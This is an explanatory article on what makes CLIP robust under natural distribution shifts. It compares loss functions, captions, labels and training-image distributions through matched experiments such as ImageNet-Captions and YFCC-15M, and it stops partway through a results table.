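# What makes image-text models robust when the training images are held fixed: loss, captions and prompts compared

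## Background: how CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier, and how robustness is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It learned to recognise what is in a picture from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. Earlier image classifiers had mostly learned from pictures that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories. The standard collection of that kind is ImageNet, whose most common version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, including payphones, acorn squash and many dog breeds.

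A classifier trained on ImageNet usually does worse on images that differ from ImageNet's in ordinary ways, such as photos taken by other people, sketches, or a chair lying on its side. A difference between training and test images is called a natural distribution shift when it arises in real data, and a synthetic shift when it comes from editing the pixels, for instance by adding noise or blur. CLIP lost far less accuracy under natural shifts than ImageNet classifiers did. That result alone doesn't explain why, because CLIP's training differed from ordinary training in several ways at once, as Fang, Ilharco and colleagues point out in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these differences with matched comparisons, in which models share their training images and differ in one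 chosen factor.

### How CLIP learns and how it classifies

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a snippet of text into a vector of the same length. At each training step, the encoders process a batch of N images and their N captions. This gives N² possible image-caption pairs, of which N are correct. Training adjusts the weights of both encoders so that the vectors in a correct pair point in nearly the same direction and those in an incorrect pair point in different directions. *CLIP*, OpenAI's post announcing the model, describes the task as identifying which of 32,768 randomly sampled snippets belongs to a given image.

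To write the loss down, let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both of length 1, so that the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Dividing by a positive number $\tau$, the temperature, which CLIP learns along with its weights, gives the similarity score $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$. The contrastive loss for the batch is then

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}}}\right).$$

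The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$, out of all the images. A model that spread its probability evenly over 32,768 candidates would have a loss of about 10.4, and a perfect model's loss would approach zero. The wrong captions are those of the other images in the batch, so a larger batch requires finer distinctions. Several of 32,768 captions may well mention a duck, for example, and then the word "duck" is not enough to identify the right one.

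OpenAI chose this loss because it was more efficient. Its researchers first tried training the network to generate text from the image, but in small and medium-sized experiments they found the contrastive version 4 to 10 times more efficient at ImageNet classification.

The trained model has no built-in list of categories. To sort photographs into dogs and cats, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", runs both through the text encoder, and assigns each picture to the text whose vector is closer. If $u$ is the picture's vector and $v_k$ is the text vector of class $k$, the predicted class is the $k$ with the largest $u \cdot v_k$. This is a zero-shot text classifier, where "zero-shot" means that the user supplies no labelled examples of the task. The phrase around the class name is called the prompt template. Users can average the text vectors of several templates, or of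 several synonyms such as "microwave" and "microwave oven". The wording affects the results, and OpenAI warned that getting good ones sometimes took trial and error.

### Labels, image-only training and linear probes

Like CLIP, an ordinary ImageNet classifier has an image encoder, but the encoder is followed by a linear layer with one weight vector $w_k$ for each class. Label-supervised training adjusts the encoder and layer together to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for an image with encoder output $h$ and correct class $y$ is $-\log\left(e^{w_y \cdot h} / \sum_k e^{w_k \cdot h}\right)$. This has the same form as the first half of CLIP's loss, but the vectors $w_k$ are free parameters, one for each class in a fixed list, so every photograph of a payphone has the same target. In CLIP, the corresponding vectors come from the text encoder, and two photographs of payphones will usually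 have different captions. Hand labelling is expensive (the full ImageNet project took more than 25,000 workers). A cheaper method is to search an image's caption for class names and treat a match as the label. Researchers can use these caption-derived labels to train an ordinary classifier on web images that nobody has sorted.

Image-only self-supervised training uses neither text nor labels. SimCLR, a widely used method, makes two altered copies of each image by randomly cropping it, mirroring it or changing its colours. Two copies of the same image count as a matching pair, and copies of different images count as mismatched pairs. SimCLR's loss is therefore contrastive, like CLIP's, but with a second altered copy of the image in place of the caption. The trained encoder does not assign class names to images, so it needs a classifier on top before it can be tested on ImageNet.

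A linear probe is the simplest way to add a classifier to a trained encoder. The researcher freezes the encoder, computes its outputs for a set of labelled images, and fits a linear classifier to those outputs. Because the encoder doesn't change, the probe's accuracy shows how well a linear rule can separate the classes using what the encoder already computes. Probes work on any encoder, including CLIP's, though in OpenAI's experiments, fitting a probe to ImageNet reduced CLIP's robustness.

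### The shifted test sets

Robustness experiments use two accuracies for each model. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on the reference test set, usually ImageNet's own, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on a test set with a shift. For CLIP the first name is a loose fit, since OpenAI did not train it on ImageNet's labelled examples, but researchers use it all the same. Five shifted sets recur throughout this literature:

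- ImageNetV2 is a fresh set of photographs whose collectors followed the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Even so, they found drops of 11 to 14 points in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).
- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), contains 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
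- *ObjectNet* shows real objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints.
- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), consists of 7,500 real photographs that its makers kept because a ResNet-50, a standard image network, got them wrong.

Some of these sets cover only part of ImageNet's class list. ObjectNet, for example, shares 113 classes with it. For these sets, researchers recompute ImageNet accuracy on the shared classes alone, so that both accuracies are measured on the same task.

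### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that a measure of robustness has to take account of accuracy on the reference set. In their example, one model scores 80 per cent on the reference set and 75 on the shifted set, and another scores 90 and 76. The second model is more accurate on the shifted set, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5. Comparing the drops is not enough either, because on ImageNetV2 each point gained on the original test set brings more than a point on the new one, so drops shrink as models improve, even without any special robustness.

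Their solution starts from a regularity. When they plotted ordinary ImageNet models with reference accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, the points fell close to a single line, the baseline trend. Write $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy that this trend predicts for a model with reference accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above or below that prediction:

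$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the reference set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted set. An ordinary model lies near the line and has $\rho$ close to zero, however accurate it is.

Taori and colleagues fitted $\beta$ using only their 78 "standard" models, which were trained on the usual ImageNet training set with no technique meant to increase robustness. They converted each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and fitted a straight line to the results. The conversion stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, so going from 85 to 95 per cent, which removes two thirds of the errors, counts for about three times as much as going from 50 to 60. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used the closely related probit scale and found that for 219 ImageNet models the line accounted for 99.6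 per cent of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy. But the trend is an empirical regularity, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and nuisance features can break it.

ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because its makers removed every picture that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Models weaker than ResNet-50 therefore score close to the chance level of 0.5 per cent, while for stronger models each further point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Because of this sharp bend in the trend, Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines below and above ResNet-50's accuracy, and Fang and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of some of their comparisons.

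A model that scores 75 per cent on ImageNet usually scores 12 points lower on ImageNetV2, according to Fang and colleagues, so $\beta(75) = 63$. CLIP models drop by about 6 points, so a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 69 per cent on ImageNetV2, giving $\rho = 69 - 63 = 6$ points. A person who scored 75 per cent on ImageNet would also score about 75 on ImageNetV2, so CLIP closes roughly half of the gap between the usual model and a person. Across the shifted sets, OpenAI reported that CLIP closed up to 75 per cent of this gap. Its zero-shot classifier matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples.

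Six points was a lot at the time. Taori and colleagues had tested 204 models, 86 of which used some technique designed for robustness, and found that these techniques gave little or no benefit on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2. The main exceptions among the more accurate models had been trained on much more data, and their gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5.

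A technique can raise a model's $\rho$ while lowering its accuracy on both test sets, as long as accuracy on the shifted set falls by less than the trend predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a technique is applied to a given model. The two measures disagreed for networks that had been hardened against adversarial examples (small edits designed to cause errors). On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, these networks' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged minus 8.5, so the untreated models were on average more accurate on that test.

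### Five candidate causes, and why size alone is not one

Fang and colleagues list five differences from ordinary ImageNet training that might explain CLIP's robustness. CLIP's training set was about 300 times larger. Its images came from a different distribution, the mix of photographs, drawings and product shots on the open web. CLIP learned from text instead of labels, its classifier was built from text prompts at test time, and its loss was contrastive. The list omits architecture because OpenAI had already compared different architectures and model sizes and found that neither affected CLIP's robustness.

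One result in OpenAI's own post hints that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images. Zero-shot CLIP scored only 88 per cent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which people score 99.75 per cent, and OpenAI gave this as an example of poor generalisation to images that the training data did not cover. This single result is not conclusive, and it does not show how much the text or the loss contributed on the kinds of image that the data did cover.

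Size is the easiest of the five to test, because a researcher can shrink a training set at random and leave everything else unchanged. Taori and colleagues trained networks on a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of ImageNet. Accuracy fell on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models stayed on the baseline trend. The same happened when they cut the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125. Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of between 1 and 80 per cent of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy changed with the size of the subset, but these models also stayed on the trend line. They found the same pattern on satellite photographs.

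This is probably because a random subset keeps roughly the same mixture of images as the full dataset. If one picture in a hundred is a sketch, about one in a hundred still is after the cut, and the model has seen less of everything. Its accuracy on sketches and photographs therefore falls together, by about the amounts the trend predicts. By the same reasoning, training on 400 million images drawn in the same way as ImageNet's should produce a more accurate model with an effective robustness near zero.

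That last step is an extrapolation, because the subsets Taori and colleagues used were all smaller than ImageNet. They acknowledged that extra data might begin to improve robustness only once accuracy on the original distribution is nearly saturated. Their one much larger case, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, had an effective robustness of minus 0.23 points on ImageNetV2, so a very large training set is not sufficient. Some large collections do help, which suggests that their content matters. Size and content are hard to separate at web scale, because anyone who collects 300 times as many pictures will almost certainly collect different kinds of pictures too.

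Matched comparisons avoid this difficulty because the models use the same images, but some isolate the remaining factors better than others. Replacing labels with captions usually changes the loss and the classifier as well as the text. One way around this is to create captions by putting each image's class name into a template, so that contrastive training gets the same information as label-supervised training. The table lists the main designs.

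| Comparison | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training on captions, or label-supervised training | Text in training, the loss and the classifier | Images, architecture of the image encoder |
| Contrastive training on captions, or on class names in a template | Content of the training text | Images, contrastive loss, text classifier |
| Contrastive training on class names in a template, or label-supervised training | The loss and the classifier | Images, category information |
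| CLIP, or SimCLR followed by training on caption-derived labels | Text in training (cut down to class-name matches), the loss and the classifier | Pool of images, architecture of the image encoder |
| Image-only contrastive training, or label-supervised training | The loss, and the use of labels to train the encoder | Images, absence of captions |
| One CLIP model with different prompts | Text at test time | Both encoders and all their training |
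| One CLIP image encoder with a text classifier, or with a linear probe | The classifier, and the labelled images used to fit it | Image encoder and its training |

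## The view that the training images decide

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the mix of images in its training set. In their view, the captions helped only indirectly. Web images already come with text, so OpenAI could train on a very varied collection without paying anyone to sort it into categories. If they are right, another method trained on the same images should be about as robust.

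The argument rests mainly on two experiments. In one, Fang and colleagues added captions to ImageNet images and checked whether robustness improved. In the other, they removed nearly all the text from a web collection on which CLIP does become robust, and checked whether robustness fell. In the slides for their conference talk, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, Fang, Wortsman and colleagues arrange the models in a two-by-two grid, by whether the training images came from ImageNet or the web and whether training used language. If language is the cause, models trained with it should be more robust whichever images they were trained on. If the images are the cause, the web-trained models should be more robust with or without language.

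### Giving ImageNet's pictures their captions back

For the first experiment, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both category labels and captions. They wanted text that people had posted with the pictures, because captions from a template or a captioning model might behave differently. They also wanted the pictures to resemble ImageNet's, so they could compare their results with those of existing models. No dataset met all these conditions.

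Fang and colleagues built their dataset by tracing ImageNet's pictures back to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied a large share of them. The autumn 2011 release of ImageNet lists web addresses for 14,197,122 images. Of these, 642,147 had Flickr addresses and belonged to the 1,000 classes of the common version, covering every class except "teddy bear". The researchers then used a program that detects duplicate images to drop every picture that was not in the actual training set. They also removed about 14,000 pictures with profane text. Eighteen entries on the standard list of profanities, among them "organ", "screw" and "sandbar", could also refer to ImageNet classes, so they checked captions containing those words by hand.

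The dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, or 36 per cent of ImageNet's training set. Each has its ImageNet label and whatever title, description and tags the photographer gave it on Flickr. For example, a picture from the class "drake" has the title "Reflected Duck" and tags such as "lake", "water" and "bird". A picture of a payphone has the title "A Phone Call at Night" and a long description that mentions the photographer's fascination with telephones. The median caption has 17 words, and about 90 per cent are in English.

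A failure to gain robustness would be uninformative if the captions had little to do with the pictures, so Fang and colleagues searched the text for each picture's class name. They found it in 52 per cent of titles, 29 per cent of descriptions and 74 per cent of tag lists, and in at least one of the three for 94 per cent of the pictures. Nearly every caption therefore contained the information in the label, along with much other information.

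### Captions against labels on the same pictures

Both models in the main test used the image encoder from the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Fang and colleagues trained one contrastively on the captions and tested it with a text classifier, and they trained the other with label supervision.

They write that any difference between the two models is due solely to the loss function. That claim is a little too strong, because the training recipes also differed. The caption model was trained for 32 passes through the data in batches of 1,024, and the label model for 90 passes in batches of 256 with a different optimiser (the rule for updating the weights).

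The captions combined title, description and tags because this combination gave the most accurate model. It scored 31.5 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 27.8 per cent without the tags and 26.2 per cent with the title alone. Keeping only English captions, as OpenAI had done, removed a fifth of the pictures and reduced accuracy to 26.5 per cent.

The label model did much better than the caption model, scoring 48.7 per cent on ImageNet against 31.5, and it also scored higher on all five shifted sets. Comparing effective robustness, however, requires a label model with the same ImageNet accuracy as the caption model. Fang and colleagues trained label models on random subsets of the pictures, and two of them come close. The one trained on 30 per cent of the pictures scored 29.3 per cent on ImageNet, and the one trained on 40 per cent scored 33.8. The caption model's 31.5 lies 49 per cent of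 the way between them. On ObjectNet the two label models scored 6.0 and 7.9, so a label model at 31.5 should score about $6.0 + 0.49 \times (7.9 - 6.0) = 6.9$. The same calculation for each test set gives the following percentages.

| Test set | Labels, 30% of pictures | Labels, 40% of pictures | Labels, interpolated | Captions, all pictures | Captions minus labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 29.3 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 0 |
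| ImageNetV2 | 23.1 | 27.6 | 25.3 | 24.0 | −1.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 10.8 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 10.9 | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 2.7 | −1.4 |
| ObjectNet | 6.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 9.1 | +2.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | +0.4 |

The caption model is slightly worse on three sets and slightly better on two. Its average without ImageNet-A is 11.7 per cent, against 12.1 for the interpolated label model. In the slides, OpenAI's CLIP beats a standard ImageNet network by between 6 and 74 points, depending on the shift. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's model was far more accurate to begin with, but the table shows no sign of a gain of that size.

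The ObjectNet difference probably isn't due to chance. Fang and colleagues also trained caption models on 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the pictures, and by the same interpolation each scores 2.2 or 2.3 points above the label models on ObjectNet. But the captions may not be responsible, because changes unrelated to language can shift accuracy on a single test set by as much. When Fang and colleagues trained the label model with stronger random cropping and mirror-image flips, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 48.7 to 54.3 per cent while its ImageNet-R accuracy fell from 21.6 to 20.8. A smaller network, ResNet-18, scored 2.4 points higher on ImageNet-R than a ResNet-50 with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. The two training recipes could therefore account for differences of one or two points in either direction. All these accuracies are also low (the caption model gets about one sketch in 37 right),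 which makes small differences hard to interpret.

### A better text encoder, and plainer text

Half a million captions may be too few to learn much about language. OpenAI's text encoder had learned from 400 million, so its vectors might contain information that a small training run cannot reproduce. To test this, Fang and colleagues paired the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP with a randomly initialized image encoder and trained the model on ImageNet-Captions. In one version they kept training the text encoder, and in another they froze it.

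Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5 per cent to 35.6 with the adjustable encoder and 38.3 with the frozen one, but effective robustness did not rise. The frozen version averaged 15.6 per cent on the four shifted sets other than ImageNet-A, the same as the interpolated average for a label model of equal ImageNet accuracy. The adjustable version averaged 14.1 per cent, compared with an interpolated 14.2. Accuracy with captions was again somewhat higher on ObjectNet and somewhat lower on ImageNet-Sketch.

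This variant is stronger evidence than the main comparison because OpenAI had trained the frozen text encoder jointly with a robust image encoder. Its text vectors therefore already belonged to a space that worked well for sketches and odd viewpoints. The new image encoder learned to match its pictures to those same vectors, but it was trained only on ImageNet's pictures. It learned to place ImageNet-like pictures correctly and became no more robust than a label model.

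Fang and colleagues also replaced each caption with the picture's class name in a template, keeping the contrastive loss. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5 to 50.5 per cent, slightly above the label model's 48.7. When they put the template in front of the full caption instead, accuracy was only 34.7 per cent. The rest of the caption therefore mostly hindered recognition of ImageNet's categories. This fits the earlier result that adding tags, where the class name appears most often, improved the captions more than adding descriptions did.

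The template model was no more robust than the label model, and may have been less robust. It had higher ImageNet accuracy but scored lower on all five shifted sets, including ImageNet-R (17.4 per cent against 21.5), ImageNet-Sketch (7.5 against 10.8) and ObjectNet (13.9 against 15.7). Both models had the same category information, so the shortfall must come from the loss, the classifier or the recipe.

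The main test changed the loss and the classifier along with the text, so a net difference in robustness near zero could be a small benefit from the captions offset by a small harm from the other two changes. The ImageNet-Captions runs can't settle this, because the template model and the caption model differ by 19 points in ImageNet accuracy. But the runs do make it unlikely that the contrastive loss itself improves robustness.

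Captions made little difference on the full ImageNet training set either. A model trained contrastively on the whole set with templates reached 76.6 per cent on ImageNet, close to an ordinary ResNet-50, and behaved like an ordinary classifier on the shifted sets. Fang and colleagues then tried several ways of adding the real captions where they had them, such as appending them to the templates or matching each picture to both texts. ImageNet accuracy stayed between 76.0 and 76.9 per cent.

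### Taking the text away from web pictures

The evidence so far is that adding captions to ImageNet's pictures does not make the models trained on them robust. It does not show whether pictures that do produce robust models would still do so without captions. For their second experiment, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a collection of 14,829,396 Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. OpenAI had included it in CLIP's training data, and CLIP models trained on it alone are more robust than ImageNet models of the same accuracy.

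Fang and colleagues started with an encoder that had never processed any text. It came from *SLIP* (Mu, Kirillov and colleagues, 2021), a paper on combining image-only and image-text training, and was a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of small patches) trained with SimCLR on the YFCC-15M images for 25 passes. The standard to match was the same kind of network, also from *SLIP*, trained with CLIP's method on the images and their captions for 25 passes.

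They then labelled the pictures by searching their titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and synonyms. A photograph of abbey ruins with the word "church" in its caption, for example, was labelled "church". Fang and colleagues discarded pictures that matched no class or several classes. This left 1,694,125 labelled images, 11.4 per cent of the collection.

The pictures were spread very unevenly across the classes. One class had 280,351 pictures, about a sixth of the total, and another had only one. Forty-seven classes had none, including the tiger shark, the espresso machine and the acorn squash. A model can hardly learn a class without examples, so the missing classes alone limited its ImageNet accuracy to about 95 per cent.

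Finally, Fang and colleagues added a classification layer to the SimCLR encoder and trained the whole network on these labels. They made only one pass through the data because accuracy on ImageNet fell from 32.1 per cent after one pass to 30.4 after two and 27.1 after five. They cite earlier work in which stopping early helped when labels were noisy, as these surely were. When they did not draw images equally from all classes, accuracy was only 15.0 per cent. Searching for synonyms as well as the main class names, and altering the training images more strongly, raised accuracy to 35.7 per cent.

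In Fang and colleagues' evaluation, the CLIP model scored 37.9 per cent on ImageNet (Mu and colleagues had measured 37.6) and averaged 19.9 per cent on the shifted sets. The model trained with SimCLR and caption-derived labels scored 35.7 and 18.8 per cent, slightly lower on both, as expected of two models on the same trend.

The ImageNet-Captions label models are the baseline for both experiments. Interpolating between these models gives the average shifted accuracy expected from ordinary training on ImageNet pictures at each model's ImageNet accuracy. The last column below shows the distance from that expectation, in points. It assumes that the YFCC averages cover ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, the four sets in Fang and colleagues' main figure.

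| Training images | Training method | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets | Distance from label models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | CLIP on captions | 31.5 | 11.7 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet-Captions | CLIP on captions, with OpenAI's text encoder frozen | 38.3 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| YFCC-15M | CLIP on captions | 37.9 | 19.9 | +4.5 |
| YFCC-15M | SimCLR, then caption-derived labels | 35.7 | 18.8 | +4.5 |

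Changing the training images makes a difference of about 4.5 points, while changing the method makes almost none. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the YFCC models are vision transformers and the others are ResNets. Architecture is unlikely to explain the gap, though, since OpenAI found that it had no effect on CLIP's robustness. The two YFCC models have the same architecture, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the agreement between their rows.

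### The labels still came from captions

One objection is that the second YFCC model still used language. Its 1.69 million labels came from titles and descriptions that people had written, so the model received some of the information in the captions.

Fang and colleagues are fairly careful to describe the experiment as a test of whether "minimal or even no language supervision" can give CLIP's robustness, and they stress that their procedure involves no language model. The SimCLR stage used no text. The labelling stage used about a ninth of the captions and reduced each one to a class name, discarding the rest, including any mention of other objects, the setting or the style of the picture, and the relations between words.

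This answer deals with most of the objection. Any model that sorts pictures into ImageNet's categories must get the categories from somewhere, and class names are about the least it could take from the captions. If CLIP's robustness came from rich descriptions, or from a text encoder that places related phrases close together, the second model should have lacked it. But the word "no" in Fang and colleagues' phrase is true only of the first stage. Captions also determine which pictures get a label, so a cleaner test would be to train a model on YFCC pictures that people had labelled without looking at the captions. Someone who photographs a church and writes "church" has probably made the church prominent in the picture.

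The experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary label-supervised training on web pictures. Fang and colleagues tried training a network from scratch on the caption-derived labels, without SimCLR, but it reached only 5.7 per cent on ImageNet after 20 passes, which they judged too low for a useful comparison with CLIP. The network that matched CLIP had image-only training on 15 million pictures, followed by a short period of training on labels.

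### What language still does

The two experiments show that learning from full captions is neither sufficient nor necessary for this robustness. Caption models trained on ImageNet's pictures lacked it, even with OpenAI's text encoder, while a model that used only class names matched CLIP on YFCC-15M. Fang and colleagues also varied the prompts of a trained CLIP model and tested image-only contrastive methods on ImageNet, and neither came close to reproducing CLIP's gains. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) adds similar evidence, reporting comparable robustness for CLIP and DINO, an image-only method, when both were trained on the same images.

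Text may still affect robustness. If a model trained without captions matches one trained with them, that proves captions are unnecessary only in that case. With other images or better captions, the model trained with captions might be more robust. Fang and colleagues had only two sources of images, and the captions for both came from Flickr. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, note that people on Flickr seldom restate what a photograph shows, so their captions tend to add context rather than describe the image. A test with such captions may well understate how much text can improve robustness. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, reply directly to Fang and colleagues with a mathematical argument that the loss and rich captions contribute to robustness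 along with the images.

Text can also affect outcomes other than accuracy under a natural shift. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on ImageNet-Captions with texts that ranged from bare class names to the full title, description and tags. With the fuller texts, a model's accuracy on a class depended less on how many training images that class had. Richer text therefore reduced the harm from uneven data on the same images where Fang and colleagues found no gain in effective robustness.

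Fang and colleagues themselves give language one important role, making varied pictures usable for training. When they searched the captions of YFCC-15M for labels to turn it into a conventional classification dataset, they had to discard more than 13 million of its 14.8 million pictures, because the captions named either no ImageNet class or several. CLIP's method can use all of them, since it needs only a caption for each picture and no agreed list of categories. *CatLIP* (2024), a paper on training with caption-derived labels at web scale, adds that image-text pairs from the web are cheaper to collect than labelled datasets. On this account, captions contributed to CLIP's robustness indirectly, by making varied training images easier and cheaper to gather.

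### What it is about the pictures

"The training distribution" is a broad answer, and Fang and colleagues do not say which property of the YFCC images makes the difference. Several of them worked on a follow-up with a wider range of data, *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). The team trained CLIP models with the same kind of image encoder on six web sources: YFCC, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, Wikipedia, selected Reddit forums, and two general collections of web images, LAION and Conceptual Captions.

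No source was best on every test set. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, those trained on the Reddit pictures had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, and all six sources followed the same trend on ImageNetV2. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had a robustness between those of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source, and so did a model trained on all 30 million pairs, so mixing the sources did not combine their strengths. Robustness depends on how well the training data suit a particular shift, and a bigger or more mixed collection isn't necessarily better. However, the six sources differ in their captions as well as their pictures, so these experiments don't show that the pictures alone caused the differences.

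For drawings and paintings, the relevant property seems to be whether the training set contains any. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions such as sketches, paintings and graphics. They ran it on about 200 million LAION images, with duplicates removed. At least 7.9 per cent of these, or 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4 per cent of ImageNet's training images. They then trained CLIP on 57 million LAION images that the classifier had labelled as photographs. This model did markedly worse on renditions, even though it had the contrastive loss and millions of web captions.

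The earlier *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training pictures that most resembled those in the test sets, and CLIP stayed far more robust than ImageNet models of the same accuracy. This seemed to conflict with the view that the training images decide robustness, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifier on the pruned data and found that at least 6.4 per cent of the pictures were still renditions. CLIP seems to need pictures in a similar style to the test images, though not near-copies of them. This supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion and makes CLIP's robustness less impressive, since good results on sketches then come more from training on sketches than from an ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of image.

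Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, varied the mix of training images directly. They added clip art, paintings and other non-photographic images to ImageNet-Captions while keeping the training set about the same size. On a test with sketches, a CLIP model trained almost entirely on photographs scored 19.5 per cent. Adding the other styles but no sketches raised the score to 30.1 per cent, and adding sketches of the tested classes as well raised it to 44.3. Variety therefore helps even with a style absent from the training images, though less than examples of that style do.

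Kempf and colleagues repeated the experiment with label-supervised classifiers, which also became more robust as the variety of styles increased, as Fang and colleagues would predict. But the CLIP models remained more robust at every level of variety, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the training images determine almost all of a model's robustness. In *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) also found that, on YFCC itself, models trained only on caption-derived labels were always less robust than models trained on the captions.

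## The view that loss and labelling matter together

Feuer and colleagues agree that the training images matter, but they give the loss a larger role than Fang and colleagues do. They think the effect of the loss depends on how well captions convert into labels. An ordinary classifier may therefore be more robust than a contrastive model on one collection of web images and less robust on another.

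To test this, Feuer and colleagues first had to train usable classifiers from scratch on caption-derived labels, which Fang and colleagues had not managed. The resulting label models reached 12 to 21 per cent accuracy on ImageNet when trained on YFCC and up to 38 per cent when trained on LAION, which is high enough for a comparison. The contrastive models and the label models both used a ResNet-50 as the image encoder.

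### From a caption to a label

The labelling method, called subset matching, extends the caption search that Fang and colleagues used. It starts from a dictionary that maps each match term to a numbered class. In the paper's example, "African elephant", "elephant" and "elephants" all map to class 10, and "zoo" maps to class 11. The example caption begins and ends with "elephant", and in between it includes "one of the younger elephants in the exhibit" and "i can't remember which zoo".

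A program cuts this caption into n-grams, which are runs of one or more consecutive words, such as "elephant one", "elephant one of" and "one". It compares each n-gram with the dictionary and finds terms for two classes. The label then depends on the matching rule:

- The strict rule accepts a picture only if its caption matches exactly one class, so it discards this one.
- The single-class rule takes the first match and ignores the rest, so it assigns class 10.
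- The multi-class rule keeps every match, up to 25 classes, so it assigns both 10 and 11. The training loss is then the sum of the losses for the assigned classes.

Under all three rules, a picture whose caption matches nothing drops out of the training set.

Feuer and colleagues checked the rules against human labels. On ImageNet pictures with their Flickr text, 90 per cent of the strict labels were right, compared with 87 per cent of the single-class labels and 69 per cent of the multi-class ones. On pictures from OpenImages, another hand-labelled collection with Flickr text, the figures were only 46, 48 and 40 per cent, and at best 8 per cent of all the pictures received a correct label. The rules probably did better on ImageNet because its makers chose pictures for particular classes, so the captions often contain the class name, whereas the OpenImages pictures were not chosen by class.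 A method that takes labels from captions will therefore do well on some web collections and badly on others, whatever the loss.

### The reversal between YFCC and LAION

The contrastive models did better in every comparison on YFCC. The table gives results for the smaller runs in per cent, and the average covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The paper's main text and appendix give different averages for most of these models, and only the appendix averages match the accuracies listed for the four individual test sets.

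| YFCC pictures | Training | ImageNet | Shifted average, main text | Shifted average, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million, random | Contrastive | 11.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2.3 million, matched with default class names | Contrastive | 14.8 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| The same 2.3 million | Labels | 12.4 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 2.2 million, matched with the researchers' own terms | Contrastive | 16.7 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
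| The same 2.2 million | Labels | 15.1 | 8.4 | 6.5 |

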